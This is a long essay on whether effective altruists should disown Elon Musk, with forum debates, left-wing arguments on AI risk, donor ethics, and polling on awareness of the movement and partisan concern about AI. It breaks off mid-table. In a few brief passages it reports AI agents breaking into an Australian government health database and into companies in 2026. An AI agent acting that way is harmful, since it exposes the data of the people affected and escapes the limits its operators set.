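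The writer granted that Musk had never formally joined the movement, but thought people could reasonably connect him with it because he had praised longtermist work and might still be funding some of it. The demolition of the whole of USAID seemed reason enough on its own to break that connection, since an honest search for fraud would not have required it.

The post also demanded that the movement "loudly and swiftly" return any money Musk was still giving. One reader gave the example of a charity that distributes medicine and publicly refuses his donations, which would please people who share its politics but leave its patients with less medicine. The writer withdrew the demand, saying they had written it in anger, and proposed instead that the movement accept Musk's money if it would fund good work, but criticise him more loudly the more it accepts.

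The immediate cause of the post was a Reddit discussion about whether animal advocates should share Richard Hanania's writing on animal welfare. Four people, most of those who had commented, thought it unfair to shun him. The writer concluded that the movement had to "pick a side" and that they could no longer call themselves an adherent until it did.

Around the time Musk bought Twitter, a much shorter post had asked whether effective altruists should disown him and refuse his money, and readers voted it down to −26. The 2025 post reached a net score of 10 and drew 21 comments. Most of the comments opposed it, and at least one person who disagreed with it voted for it because they wanted the discussion. Readers were evidently more willing to debate the question than before, but still unwilling to disown Musk.

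### Drop the label or leave

Another forum member loved effective altruism but kept meeting people at its events who wanted to talk about Musk, Thiel or the heat death of the universe. This member did not want their name tied to either man, or to the alt-right, transhumanism or accelerationism. They objected mainly that these were "obscure, foggy and unaccountable", and less that they were evil. The member argued that because effective altruists say they value openness and integrity, they should state their whole outlook plainly, including its cultural side, and expect the same of their allies. The member accepted some contact with big technology companies but wanted cooler relations with them. Readers downvoted the post heavily enough that someone asked why.

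Some longtermists have left the movement altogether. Torres recalls a colleague at the Cambridge centre for existential risk saying in 2019 that effective altruism was "the devil". Torres strongly disagreed at the time, but within a few months was "basically on board" with that view. Williams's call for humanist leadership is another way of breaking with the movement.

A member of the effective altruism movement who works for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, has given reasons to stay in the movement even though its main funders and leaders do not support a halt. Effective altruism had changed this person's career, paid for their work and given them somewhere to live. They also agreed with the typical effective altruist, on both facts and ethics, more than with the typical member of any other group.

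Leaving is the honest choice for someone who no longer believes in the ideas, but dropping the label while keeping the same ideas, colleagues and funders achieves much less. In *EA Safety* (2026), the blogger Venkatesh Rao, a friendly critic of the rationalists for nearly twenty years, points out that the movement has no formal membership. He cares about who has absorbed its methods and acts on them, whatever they call themselves. Dropping the name can also increase suspicion. Shultz's list of people made rich by Anthropic's share sale includes effective altruists who are "hiding in plain sight".

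### Reclaim the idea for the left

Garrison Lovely, who made the socialist case for longtermism in 2022, later tried to interest the left in AI risk. His 2024 Jacobin cover story, *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, opens with powerful men who would accept a future without people. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly called attempts to protect human consciousness from AI "speciesist". The computer scientist Richard Sutton told Lovely that understanding and intelligence could go on "without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, replied that such people were playing dice with humanity's future, and that building AI able to overpower us should be a crime.

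Lovely complains that socialists write about discrimination and automation but have been "conspicuously quiet" about the possibility that AI kills everyone. He thinks their own analysis of capitalism should make them worry about it:

- An AI that could do any job would be the ideal employee for an owner, because it would need no wages or breaks and could not join a union. Companies therefore have an enormous incentive to build one.
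- They are racing one another, so each has a reason to spend less time on safety.
- Once a system earns that much money, its owner will fight any attempt to switch it off. Lovely suggests that unplugging the New York Stock Exchange might be easier.

He adds that a corporation already behaves somewhat like the machine safety researchers fear, since it pursues one goal at the expense of everything else. He concludes that the dispute between people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms distracts from a more important one, between those who want AI to be more profitable and those who want it to be more humane.

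This is a good explanation of why companies take risks that their own leaders call frightening, but it explains less about governments. Two states racing for military advantage would also have reason to neglect safety, even if neither had private AI companies, so removing the profit motive from AI would not be enough. Lovely's argument also reclaims AI risk more than longtermism. It needs no premise about the distant future, so progressives who dislike longtermism can accept all of it.

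His 2026 book *Obsolete* develops the argument about labour. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) quotes the book's central claim, that "a tiny group of people" with vast resources is trying to make the rest of us obsolete. The reviewer thinks this may sound paranoid until one reads what AI companies say about replacing workers. A socialist can evidently make this case without losing every conservative reader. The book's own website carries praise from Greg Conti, an editor at large of Compact, which has attacked effective altruism, as well as from Alex Bores, the New York Democrat.

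Other writers have criticized the left for leaving the subject to its opponents. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes Joshua Achiam, then head of mission alignment at OpenAI, who wrote on X that the left had "completely abdicated" the discussion of humanity's long-range future. It attributes this to the belief that language models are just elaborate autocomplete, which spread from the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors to left-wing magazines. Bender argues that a system trained only on text cannot in principle learn what words mean, so no improvement in its abilities would change her mind. Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, compares this attitude to the right's denial of climate change twenty years ago.

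The comparison is harsh but mostly fair to people who infer from Bender's theory that AI cannot do much. In 2026 AI agents broke into an Australian government health database, and the harm to the victims did not depend on whether the agents understood what they were reading. Some left-wing politicians, most obviously Bernie Sanders, have been quicker to see this than left-wing intellectuals.

Crary would answer that the left doesn't need to reclaim longtermism. In her view, environmental and anti-racist movements were fighting for "a just and livable future" long before philosophers named concern for the future. She finds it absurd that longtermists credit themselves with starting this work. She is right about the history, but those movements have said little about engineered pandemics or AI that escapes control, and someone on the left has to work out a position on both.

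### Criticise acts, not people

One of the first people to reply to the post about Musk asked whether its author wanted leaders to denounce the decision to close USAID or Musk himself. Several commenters preferred to criticise the decision. One suggested that people change their behaviour more easily when critics attack only what they did. The commenter's example of good criticism was a forum post against cuts to PEPFAR, the American programme that treats HIV abroad.

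The same commenters wanted the movement to stay out of party politics. They thought it healthy that effective altruists do not coordinate to endorse or reject people, because members disagree about politics and no political position defines the movement. They also thought it wise to avoid fights unrelated to the movement's goals. This rule still allows plenty of criticism, for example of the closure of a health programme, which directly affects those goals.

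Rao has long kept this kind of distance in private. He calls his rationalist acquaintances "friends with footnotes", meaning that he likes and respects them but doesn't accept their basic ideas or any duty to defend what they do. For years he kept most of his disagreements out of print to protect the friendships. By September 2026 he thought the community had become too powerful for that and published a long critique of its ideas, though he still avoided attacking his friends personally.

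The weakness of judging each act separately is that people sometimes have to judge the person. Anyone deciding whether to invite Musk to a conference, or to rely on his promise of a grant, has to consider his pattern of behavior over many years, which this approach would hide.

### Keep talking to whoever holds power

Some effective altruists think their most important audience is the people who run the American government and the people who build AI. One commenter on the Musk post observed that Musk belonged to both groups, argued that both were tired of denunciations, and thought public condemnation would achieve nothing with them. The commenter wanted detailed explanations of particular claims, written so that opponents would recognise their own views in them.

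*conflicted on ai politics*, by a programmer who wants AI to slow down, describes the same problem with allies on the left. Some people oppose AI because it threatens artists' work or automates jobs. The programmer thinks these objections are mostly mistaken, since past technology left the world with more artists than ever, but also thinks these people would push AI policy in the right direction. Successful political movements, the post argues, usually have to accept members "with very different values". The programmer is torn between welcoming these people and correcting them.

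Humans First, which organises conservatives against the AI industry, also employs a head of left coalition, Alex McCoy. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he says that people now worry about jobs and other everyday matters, but that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. Safety researchers have often feared that such worries would keep extinction risk out of legislation. McCoy argues instead that they may be what gets lawmakers to discuss it at all.

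Researchers can talk to people in power and still criticise them, as plenty of lobbyists do. This is harder when an official will meet them only if they withhold criticism.

### Does silence count as consent?

According to the Musk post, the movement's silence looked like approval. Musk had funded its work and knew some of its leading figures, and he then attacked the kind of aid that effective altruists recommend.

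Critics answered that many prominent effective altruists had not been silent. MacAskill and Singer, for example, both criticised the aid cuts in 2025. Others said that nobody owed the public a statement about a man who had never called himself an effective altruist. A duty to condemn can also spread without limit. The post criticised Musk, then the Reddit users who defended Hanania, then the moderators who had not condemned those users. The same reasoning could justify condemning everyone who had not condemned the moderators.

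Silence is good evidence of approval only when people who disapproved would probably have spoken. Effective altruists had better reason than most to speak about USAID, because few outsiders know as much about what saves lives cheaply. But many also kept quiet when the administration attacked their own movement, as Olvera complains, so their silence about Musk is probably not a sign that they admire him.

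### Can a movement without leaders disown anyone?

Nobody can expel Musk from effective altruism, because nobody decides who belongs to it. The post's author replied that senior figures can still make their views known. The Centre for Effective Altruism did so in 2023 when it condemned Bostrom's email, although many members disliked the result.

Elsewhere on the forum, members have disagreed about whether a large movement needs formal procedures for excluding unwanted people. One side thinks informal reputation works only in communities small enough for everyone to know each other. The other replies that political parties and social movements are far larger and usually manage without committees to purge people. That is roughly true of American parties, but Britain's Labour Party has an elaborate system for expelling members. Labour also has a membership list, which effective altruism lacks.

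Members of a movement with no boundary can also be tempted to draw one wherever it is convenient. One member complained that effective altruists distance themselves from a funder or an event when it becomes controversial, as they did with Manifest. The member reasonably argued that if they do this, they should not take credit for the good work of organisations that reject the label. The same member suggested copying religions and political parties, which have sub-groups that let people support the whole while rejecting part of it, as Lutherans can be Christians without having to answer for the Pope.

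The longest argument under the Musk post was about "due process". A lawyer pointed out that condemning someone's political beliefs differs from condemning his actions as one of the most powerful people in government. The lawyer's opponent replied that the post was an attempt to condemn Musk "before there has even been a trial", and that anyone who thought the matter important should make a careful case about one or two clearly harmful acts.

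The lawyer answered that due process binds governments and, in a looser sense, bodies such as universities that punish their own members. It does not bind citizens who criticise a senior official. Even if it did, Musk would have a poor case under the test that the US Supreme Court set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* in 1976. The test weighs three things, and the lawyer applied each of them to Musk:

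- **What the person stands to lose.** Musk would lose very little if effective altruists criticised him.
- **The risk of error, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it.** Nobody disputed that Musk had made the statements in question, so safeguards would add little.
- **The burden of the extra procedure.** Musk made new troubling statements almost daily, and a small movement could not hold a hearing on each.

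The lawyer added that a movement cannot subpoena anyone, and that Musk owns a large platform on which to reply.

His opponent conceded that individuals may criticise whomever they like, but objected that the post was a call for a community to *disown* someone and pick a side. This could affect members who support Musk, and the opponent asked whether they would lose their jobs or grants, or have to keep quiet. The opponent also thought the lawyer had misplaced the risk of error, which lay in judging whether Musk's statements were false, not in establishing that he had made them. In response to the concern about the burden of a procedure, the opponent said that a prosecutor could not skip the trial because a suspect had committed too many crimes. The opponent wanted only a modest, improvised procedure, like the one the movement's community health team uses for complaints, so that people could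 criticise and improve it.

The lawyer was right that criticism doesn't require a hearing, though someone who writes that closing USAID was a disgrace still needs evidence. The opponent was right that punishment requires a fair process. An organisation that bars people from its conferences or cuts off their funding should tell them why and hear their side. The post was mainly a call for statements, which need little process, but the phrase "pick a side" was vague enough to justify the opponent's worry.

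### Is guilt by association a fallacy?

Some commenters thought there was hardly any association to end. One described Musk's link to effective altruism as a vague endorsement of a book and some remarks about AI safety that his actions contradicted. This commenter argued that effective altruists had needed to denounce Bankman-Fried because they had made him a poster boy, which they had never done with Musk. Another reader replied that Musk had spoken at EA Global in 2015 and given $10 million for AI safety research. The first commenter admitted that this was more than they had realised, but answered that it was ten years old. They added that Musk had also given money to the Transgender Law Center in 2011, and that nobody thinks the Center shares his present opinions.

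That comparison is only partly convincing, because Musk praised MacAskill's book as recently as 2022. But his praise is better evidence of his own views than of MacAskill's, since MacAskill had no control over it. The New Republic nevertheless took the praise as a sign of "billionaire politics".

Logic textbooks call it a fallacy to reject a claim because of who believes it, since a claim can be true whoever believes it. Association can still be weak evidence. Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that an unread book mainly serves the interests of the very rich, and that billionaires are twice as likely to praise a book that does as one that doesn't. If a billionaire praises it, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:2, and the chance rises to 33 percent. Once you have read the book, you can judge its arguments directly, and the praise should hardly matter.

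Anyone who counts Musk's praise against longtermism should also count the hostility of Thiel, Andreessen and the Trump administration in its favour.

The right uses the same method against AI safety. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) describes a "sprawling network" of campaign committees, charities and researchers with ties to effective altruism, and presents it as evidence of a premeditated campaign for a government-imposed slowdown. The article appeared in The Stanford Review, a conservative student paper that Thiel co-founded. Thiel's link to the paper doesn't refute Wang, just as a grant from Coefficient Giving doesn't refute a researcher who warns about AI, but both connections are reasons to check the work more carefully.

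Molly White's essay *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, makes a more useful comparison between effective altruists and effective accelerationists. She argues that effective altruists often want to build AI more slowly but "push for developing it nonetheless". Because she is criticizing what the two groups want, effective altruists cannot answer her by disowning anyone, though those who want to halt AI development can answer by saying so.

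### Does taking the money make you complicit?

The reader who imagined the medicine charity distinguished money obtained through crime, which a charity should refuse, from money given by someone whose politics the charity dislikes. A bednet charity that saves a life for about every $4,000 would save about 250 fewer people if it turned down $1 million from Musk. Refusing would help the people it serves only if accepting the gift would cost the charity more than $1 million in other ways, for example by driving away other donors.

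This argument is strong for bednets, because a donor's opinions cannot change what a bednet does. It is weaker for research and advocacy. A think tank that depends on one billionaire may avoid subjects that would annoy him, even without being asked. A gift can also improve the donor's reputation, which he can then use to do harm.

FTX shows how much damage ties to a billionaire can do. According to Crary, Bankman-Fried's Future Fund had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which MacAskill advised. MacAskill and the fund's other advisers resigned a day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Crary cites reporting that some effective altruists had raised concerns about Bankman-Fried's ethics as early as 2018. People who took the money without knowing about the fraud were not accomplices to it, but those who heard the warnings should have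 looked into them.

Crary considers the fraud a "sideshow". She thinks longtermist organisations would be just as corrupt if every donor obeyed the law, because they tell rich people that they are world saviours and never ask whether the system that made those people rich is unjust. Refusing Musk's money would not satisfy her if the movement replaced it with Moskovitz's. Her argument is too broad, though. If any gift from a great fortune corrupts the recipient, it also corrupts universities, hospitals and many left-wing magazines. A more workable standard is whether the recipient still publicly criticises the donor. A long-standing member insisted on the forum that honouring billionaires out of loyalty has never been a principle of effective altruism, and that members had for years criticised even its biggest funders, particularly over their political donations.

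The revised proposal in the Musk post, to criticise him more as you take more of his money, has the right idea, but large grants usually make people more polite. An organisation could protect itself better by capping the share of its budget that comes from any one donor.

### Would disavowal change anything?

Many people in AI ethics would not care much whether effective altruists disowned Musk, because they object to the movement's priorities, which disowning him would not change.

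AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies how automated systems affect people, makes a moderate version of this case. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take both present and long-term risks seriously. But they think debates about superintelligence get far too much attention, and that both extremes, the expectation of salvation and the expectation of extinction, miss the question of who is responsible for what an AI system does. They want policy to focus on accountability instead of "longtermist abstractions".

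The researchers Lovely interviewed for his cover story, including Joy Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, have studied the harm that biased and faulty models already do. People in their field mostly told him they expect more of this harm, such as discrimination in prison sentences and loans, and workplaces run like Amazon warehouses. They often argue that talk of extinction distracts from these problems and makes AI companies' products sound more powerful than they are.

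Some people on the other side have admitted part of this. In 2022 Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that some people who work on long-term AI policy ignore or minimise the immediate problems. Nick Beckstead added a note to his thesis disavowing the view that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable, but Crary observes that he has not given up the reasoning that led him to rank them as more important to save.

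The critics are right that researchers would give up little by making a statement about Musk. They are less convincing when they assume that attention to future harms must come at the expense of present ones. Sam Bowman, an AI researcher who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, has also worked on reducing bias in language models and reviewed papers for the main AI ethics conference. Outside audits and liability for developers would help with both present and future harms. But a grant-maker cannot spend the same dollar on both, so a movement that wanted to show it had changed could start with its grants.

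### Would denunciation cost influence?

The commenter who wanted to influence officials thought that "pearl-clutching" campaigns seemed unserious to people such as J. D. Vance, who has worked in both technology and government. The commenter argued that if activists believed something was important, they would study it, understand their opponents and try to persuade them. Another commenter agreed that a detailed explanation was more likely to win over sympathetic conservatives, but would not hold back from criticising politicians merely because they were "sensitive, powerful and have some public support". This second commenter added that if Musk shut down AI safety institutes, people in AI safety should be free to point out that this contradicts what he says he cares about.

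Events since then suggest that caution gives little protection. The Centre for Effective Altruism reportedly kept democracy off the programme at its San Francisco conference, and the Pentagon denounced the movement anyway. Amodei had refused the Pentagon's terms and was the subject of a hostile memo, yet he was at the White House within days of the memo's exposure. MacAskill had publicly criticised Musk, who still backed Amodei's call for a slowdown more than a year later. These cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because Amodei runs a company the government needs, while an official offended by a small think tank may stop contacting it.

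Staying on good terms with the industry also has drawbacks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge, has spent years discussing advanced AI with left-leaning academics. He told Transformer that people regularly call him a useful idiot for Big Tech. A researcher who keeps quiet about Musk to please Republicans may lose the trust of the progressives whose support a strict AI law also needs.

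People in different jobs can reasonably differ in how publicly they distance themselves. Someone who briefs Republican senators on AI audits may have good reason not to post about Musk, but a philosopher whose book Musk recommended has good reason to explain where the two of them disagree.

### What does the movement owe its conservative members?

Fewer than one in twenty effective altruists lean right, so a demand to pick a side could easily drive most of that minority out. Some, such as Geoffrey Miller, seem neutral or favourable towards Musk. The writer who made the demand in a post denied that it was partisan, saying they would have asked effective altruists to condemn a left-wing government just as strongly if it had scrapped USAID as an instrument of American imperialism and spent the money at home.

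This is a good test, and criticism of the aid cuts passes it. Conservatives can join in that criticism without giving up their politics, since many people who distrust foreign aid still approve of cheap malaria nets. The demand to condemn everyone who defends Hanania is more likely to fail, unless people apply the same rule to members who share work by left-wing writers who hold ugly opinions.

Another member drew a more tactical conclusion from an earlier survey. Because effective altruists recruit leftists and liberals most easily, the member would present the movement to Yale law students as a way to fight global inequality, but keep the existing message for technology workers who want to earn to give. Within the movement, however, the member wanted arguments between the left and centre-left to stay rare, because libertarians and many liberals would leave if such arguments took over. The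 member also thought effective altruists should spend more time on right-wing ideas, their most likely blind spot.

Different pitches for different audiences can become misleading if recruits discover that they were given different descriptions of the same movement. But the point about blind spots is sound. The movement should apply the same standards to conservatives as to everyone else and take their arguments seriously, though it need not stay silent about what politicians they voted for have done.

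### How the attacks of 2026 changed the choices

The administration's campaign against effective altruism made it less urgent to disown Musk, because fewer people will mistake the movement for a branch of the tech right when senior officials present it as the enemy. Critics now most often mention its association with Anthropic. Jacobin also reports that Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, recently hired Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm and was convicted for her part in the fraud. The decision caused an uproar. Ellison testified against Bankman-Fried, and people who have been punished need jobs, but a movement still trying to recover from FTX could have expected the reaction.

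Dropping the label has become more tempting but less useful, because Wang and Trump's adviser both looked for connections, which a new name does not hide. Someone who quits now may also look frightened, even if they had been planning to leave for years.

Reclaiming AI risk for the left has become easier, because Trump's allies no longer appear to own the cause, but it has also become riskier. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes accounts on X that accuse people who warn about AI of running a paid campaign for left-wing or globalist agendas, and finds that industry insiders and political groups have spread the accusation. Every openly socialist argument for restraining AI gives the accusers another example to cite.

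It is harder to stay non-partisan when one party's government has named you as an opponent, and Singer did not try. In his reply, which Jamil posted, he attacked the administration for cutting aid to the poorest people while cutting taxes for the rich, and advised it to attack others less before the midterms. Effective altruists who prefer to criticise actions could have made his point about aid without giving electoral advice.

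People who want to keep talking to those in power now have more policymakers to approach. The White House Accord gave them an opening with the administration, and Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. A researcher who spent 2025 avoiding criticizing Musk to keep Republicans' trust will have to explain that silence to the new committee chairs.

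## Does association with billionaires or parties change public support?

Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud did little to change what most Americans think of effective altruism, because hardly any of them know what it is. Political allegiance is more clearly linked to opinion of AI. Since 2023, liberals have become far more afraid of it than conservatives. Nobody seems to have measured whether disowning Musk would gain or lose the movement any support, though people on both sides of that debate often write as if the effect were known.

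### Few Americans know what effective altruism is

Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* describes a survey of 6,130 Americans in April 2022, seven months before FTX collapsed. Nineteen percent said they had heard of the movement, but only 2.6 percent passed the strictest checks. The movement was still not widely known in October 2023, around the start of Bankman-Fried's trial, when about 16 percent said they had heard of it and between 1 and 3 percent passed, depending on how strict the check was.

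Polls without such checks can mislead badly. YouGov reported after the collapse that 22 percent of Americans were familiar with effective altruism and that 81 percent of those approved of it. Rethink Priorities called the 22 percent "exceptionally unlikely to be true" in *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*. Many people apparently recognise the words "effective" and "altruism" and assume they know the term.

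The organisation's later survey, Pulse, shows how the checks work. Respondents pick the terms they have heard of from a list, say whether they understand them, and explain effective altruism in their own words. To pass the strict check, they must clearly mention a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity, or a person or scandal linked to the movement. The list also includes an invented term, "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which 8 percent of respondents said they had heard of, compared with 5 percent for "longtermism".

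Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025, while Musk was running DOGE, and published the results on the forum of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Twelve percent said they had heard of effective altruism, but only 1–2 percent passed a lenient check of whether they had, and under 1 percent passed a strict one. About as many people recognised MacAskill or Bostrom as recognised an invented name. Musk's praise for their books is therefore very unlikely to have damaged their reputation with the public, because almost no one seems to have heard of them.

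### What the FTX scandal changed

Of the few people who knew about the movement in 2025, 65–70 percent viewed it positively and 20–28 percent negatively. These percentages could easily be wrong by ten points, because 1–2 percent of 5,600 is only about 56 to 112 people. Rethink Priorities had also found mostly positive views in 2024.

People who had heard of FTX rated the movement lower, at an average of 4.4 against 5.6 among those who passed the strict check. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the scandal may not have caused it. People who remember FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, probably follow the news more closely than others and may have read other criticism of effective altruism. Far more Americans had heard of FTX (16 percent) than knew what effective altruism was, so most of those who had heard of FTX could not have blamed the movement for the scandal.

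The FTX scandal hurt the movement much more among its own members. By December 2022, their average satisfaction with effective altruism had fallen by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale, and over 30 percent said they had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures. Students were less concerned; of 233 who had come across the movement, only 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what effective altruism meant or where they had heard of it. Fundraisers reported that most major donors had barely changed their giving, though a few had become more cautious. Ties to a disgraced billionaire therefore seem to matter most to people who already know the movement well.

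### Opinion once people hear a description

Rethink Priorities also described effective altruism to people who had not heard of it. The short description gave the example of comparing charities by how much they achieve per dollar and named the movement's main causes, including AI. Fifty-seven percent responded positively, 36 percent neutrally and 7 percent negatively.

Sixty-seven percent of Democrats viewed the description positively and 4 percent negatively, compared with 50 and 10 percent of Republicans. Support had fallen slightly since the summer of 2024, most of all among Republicans, older people and people with less education. Musk's work for Trump probably does not explain the drop, because the description did not mention Musk and Republicans mostly approved of him. The Republican Party's new hostility to foreign aid is a more plausible explanation, but the survey was not designed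 to test it.

In the October 2026 reply that Jamil posted, Peter Singer cites a more recent source, The Economist, for the claim that effective altruism "enjoys majority support" among people familiar with its tenets, and contrasts this with Trump's net approval of −26. He gives no percentage, sample size or question wording. The claim is believable, since a majority also liked Rethink Priorities' description of effective altruism, but the contrast with Trump is unfair. Nearly every American has an opinion of Trump after years of attacks on him, whereas most people who hear a friendly description of effective altruism have never heard the case against it.

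Many Americans probably first heard of effective altruism through the Pentagon's posts, which present it as an enemy. Someone who first heard of it through the phrase "Americanism, not effective altruism" may judge it very differently from someone who first read about it in connection with comparing charities. The surveys from 2022 to 2025 cannot show how large that difference is.

### Is a party gap opening over AI?

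Politico found that 63 percent of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the result on 16 September, the same day as the Pentagon's second post, so the interviews took place too early to show much effect from the administration's campaign. The result is more useful as a measure of opinion before most people had heard the attacks than as a sign that opposition to AI grew after the campaign began, which is how Forlini cites it.

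Fear of AI was still widespread two weeks later. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This result can't be compared directly with Politico's because the questions differ. Quinnipiac did repeat one question from March, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had hardly changed, at 53 percent.

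In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74 percent of people had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Amodei, Altman and Musk had all just called for a slowdown, so distrust of these leaders evidently did not stop most people from worrying about AI. It may have added to their worry, since 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own.

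These national figures hide a growing political divide. The parties barely differed in August 2023, when WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported that 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern has risen sharply among liberals since 2023 and stayed flat among conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wide gap between the parties a few days after Trump called the danger a hoax. The gap was much narrower in *Trump and AI* (2026), which asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between safety and innovation.

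| Question | Date | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could threaten human existence (WIOD) | August 2023 | 75% | 78% | −3 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, by ideology (YouGov) | 2023 | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| The same question (YouGov) | 2026 | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| Safety matters more than innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 15–16 September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
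| Risks from AI are very serious (YouGov) | 18–21 September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |

The 7-point gap could be chance, because the margin of error for the difference is around 8 points if about a third of the sample belonged to each party. The two larger gaps are less likely to be chance. The comparison between 2023 and 2026 is the best evidence of a trend because YouGov asked about the same fear each time. Americans now disagree by party about how serious the danger is, but large majorities in both parties still put safety first.

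Republicans have not simply adopted Trump's position on AI either. *Trump and AI* found that 77 percent of Republicans approved of his work as president but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy, while 42 percent were unsure. Since 73 percent of Republicans put safety first and 42 percent thought Trump put innovation first, at least 15 percent must have given both answers and so knowingly disagreed with him. Those who were unsure could still move either way as Republican politicians talk more about AI.

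The September attacks may have widened the gap, but a single poll taken that week can't show whether they did. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a good starting point for comparison because the centre asked about 1,300 adults the same questions in February and March and again in June and July, and it reports the answers by party. A third round would show how opinion has changed since the summer.

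### Lovely's case for partisan allies

Some people in AI safety fear that funding partisan groups will turn the other party against them. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (30 November 2026), Garrison Lovely argued that politics doesn't work this way for a cause as popular and prominent as AI regulation has become. He thinks backing a popular cause improves a politician's image without harming the cause's.

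Lovely draws his evidence from recent American politics. Trump faced fierce partisan criticism over tariffs and over what Lovely calls the occupation of Minneapolis. He retreated on both, and Lovely thinks he did so because the policies were unpopular. Joe Biden's handling of the border was also unpopular, and Republican criticism did not make him want to loosen border policy further. When Bernie Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which record passing cars' number plates, many right-wing users of X said they disliked him but agreed with him.

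Lovely wants AI safety groups to seek allies with large audiences, many of whom are partisan, and wants donors to fund right-wing groups as well as left-wing ones. He argues that few organisations will refuse a grant because the donor also funds the other side, since corporations routinely fund both. He says donors as famous for their politics as George Soros or Charles Koch may be an exception. He also thinks Trump may be the only person whose agreement is both necessary and sufficient for a pause, and that only heavy political pressure will make him do something he expects to hurt the stock market.

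The Trump and Biden cases show that politicians respond to public opinion, but they don't show whether partisan backing changes it. A president can drop an unpopular policy while most of his own voters still support it. The Sanders example is more relevant, but the people who replied to him had probably already made up their minds about surveillance. Their replies don't show how his endorsement affected conservatives who had no opinion of the cameras.

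It is also doubtful that the cause meets Lovely's condition of being prominent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves only about 2 percent who thought it likely and did name AI. Roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely therefore named AI, hardly more than the share among voters in general. AI received far more attention in September, but few voters named it as their top issue before the November election.

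### What party cues did to climate change

In political science, a party cue is information about which party or politician supports a policy. In experiments that the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, American students mostly supported whichever welfare policy they believed their party backed, even if that meant liberals supporting a harsh policy or conservatives a generous one. They also denied that party had influenced them. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope found in 2019 that many Republicans would move left or right on an issue depending on which position researchers attributed to Trump.

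Stephen Nicholson's *Polarizing Cues* (2012) is more troubling for Lovely. It found that backing from their own party's leader did little to persuade people, whereas backing from the other party's leader drove them away. Somewhat reassuringly, John Bullock found in 2011 that people given detailed information about a policy relied on its content at least as much as on party. The danger of losing support is greatest for policies that voters know little about, such as audits of AI models.

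Opinion on climate change split by party over a longer period. In 1997, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans. YouGov's figures on AI show the same pattern, with one side becoming much more worried and the other staying roughly where it was.

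Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula examined decades of news coverage for a 2021 study of this divide. They concluded that Republican voters had reacted against Democratic politicians' climate messages, which were common in the news long before many Republican leaders openly denied the problem. If they are right, prominent Democrats helped turn Republicans against a cause that had been popular with both parties, which Lovely thinks does not happen.

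AI differs from climate change in some ways that support Lovely's view. Conservatives such as Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon demand strict controls on AI, so Republican voters hear both sides from people they trust. Some causes also stay popular despite partisan backing. Large majorities of both parties have supported background checks on private gun sales for years, although Democrats are the main advocates. Yet Congress has never required checks for all sales, so broad public support is not always enough to pass a law.

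In YouGov's comparison, conservatives' concern about AI fell by only one point between 2023 and 2026, and the gap between them and liberals opened because liberals became more worried. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Democratic backing repelled conservatives. Some of those liberals may have been reacting to Trump, since 86 percent of Democrats disapproved of his AI policy. But AI agents also broke into real companies and a government database during this period, and one might expect that to frighten everyone. Conservative concern may have stayed flat because such events raised it while party loyalty lowered it.

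Lovely could accept a wider gap in support between the parties in exchange for more support overall. That trade would make sense in an election decided by a majority of voters, but it makes less sense for a federal law, because Democrats will lack the votes to end a filibuster or override Trump's veto. If Trump's agreement matters as much as Lovely believes, losing Republican voters would be especially damaging. His advice to fund conservative groups is therefore sounder than his claim that partisan backing does no harm.

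### A study that could measure the effect of disowning Musk

None of this research measures how disowning Musk would affect public support. The surveys taken after FTX's collapse come closest, but Bankman-Fried was a major donor convicted of fraud, whereas Musk never joined the movement and remains popular with many Republicans. Experiments on party cues usually test support for a policy, not willingness to join a movement or give it money.

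A researcher could start with a survey experiment in which everyone reads Rethink Priorities' description of effective altruism and a computer randomly chooses what else each person reads.

| Added to the description | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Ordinary support for the movement |
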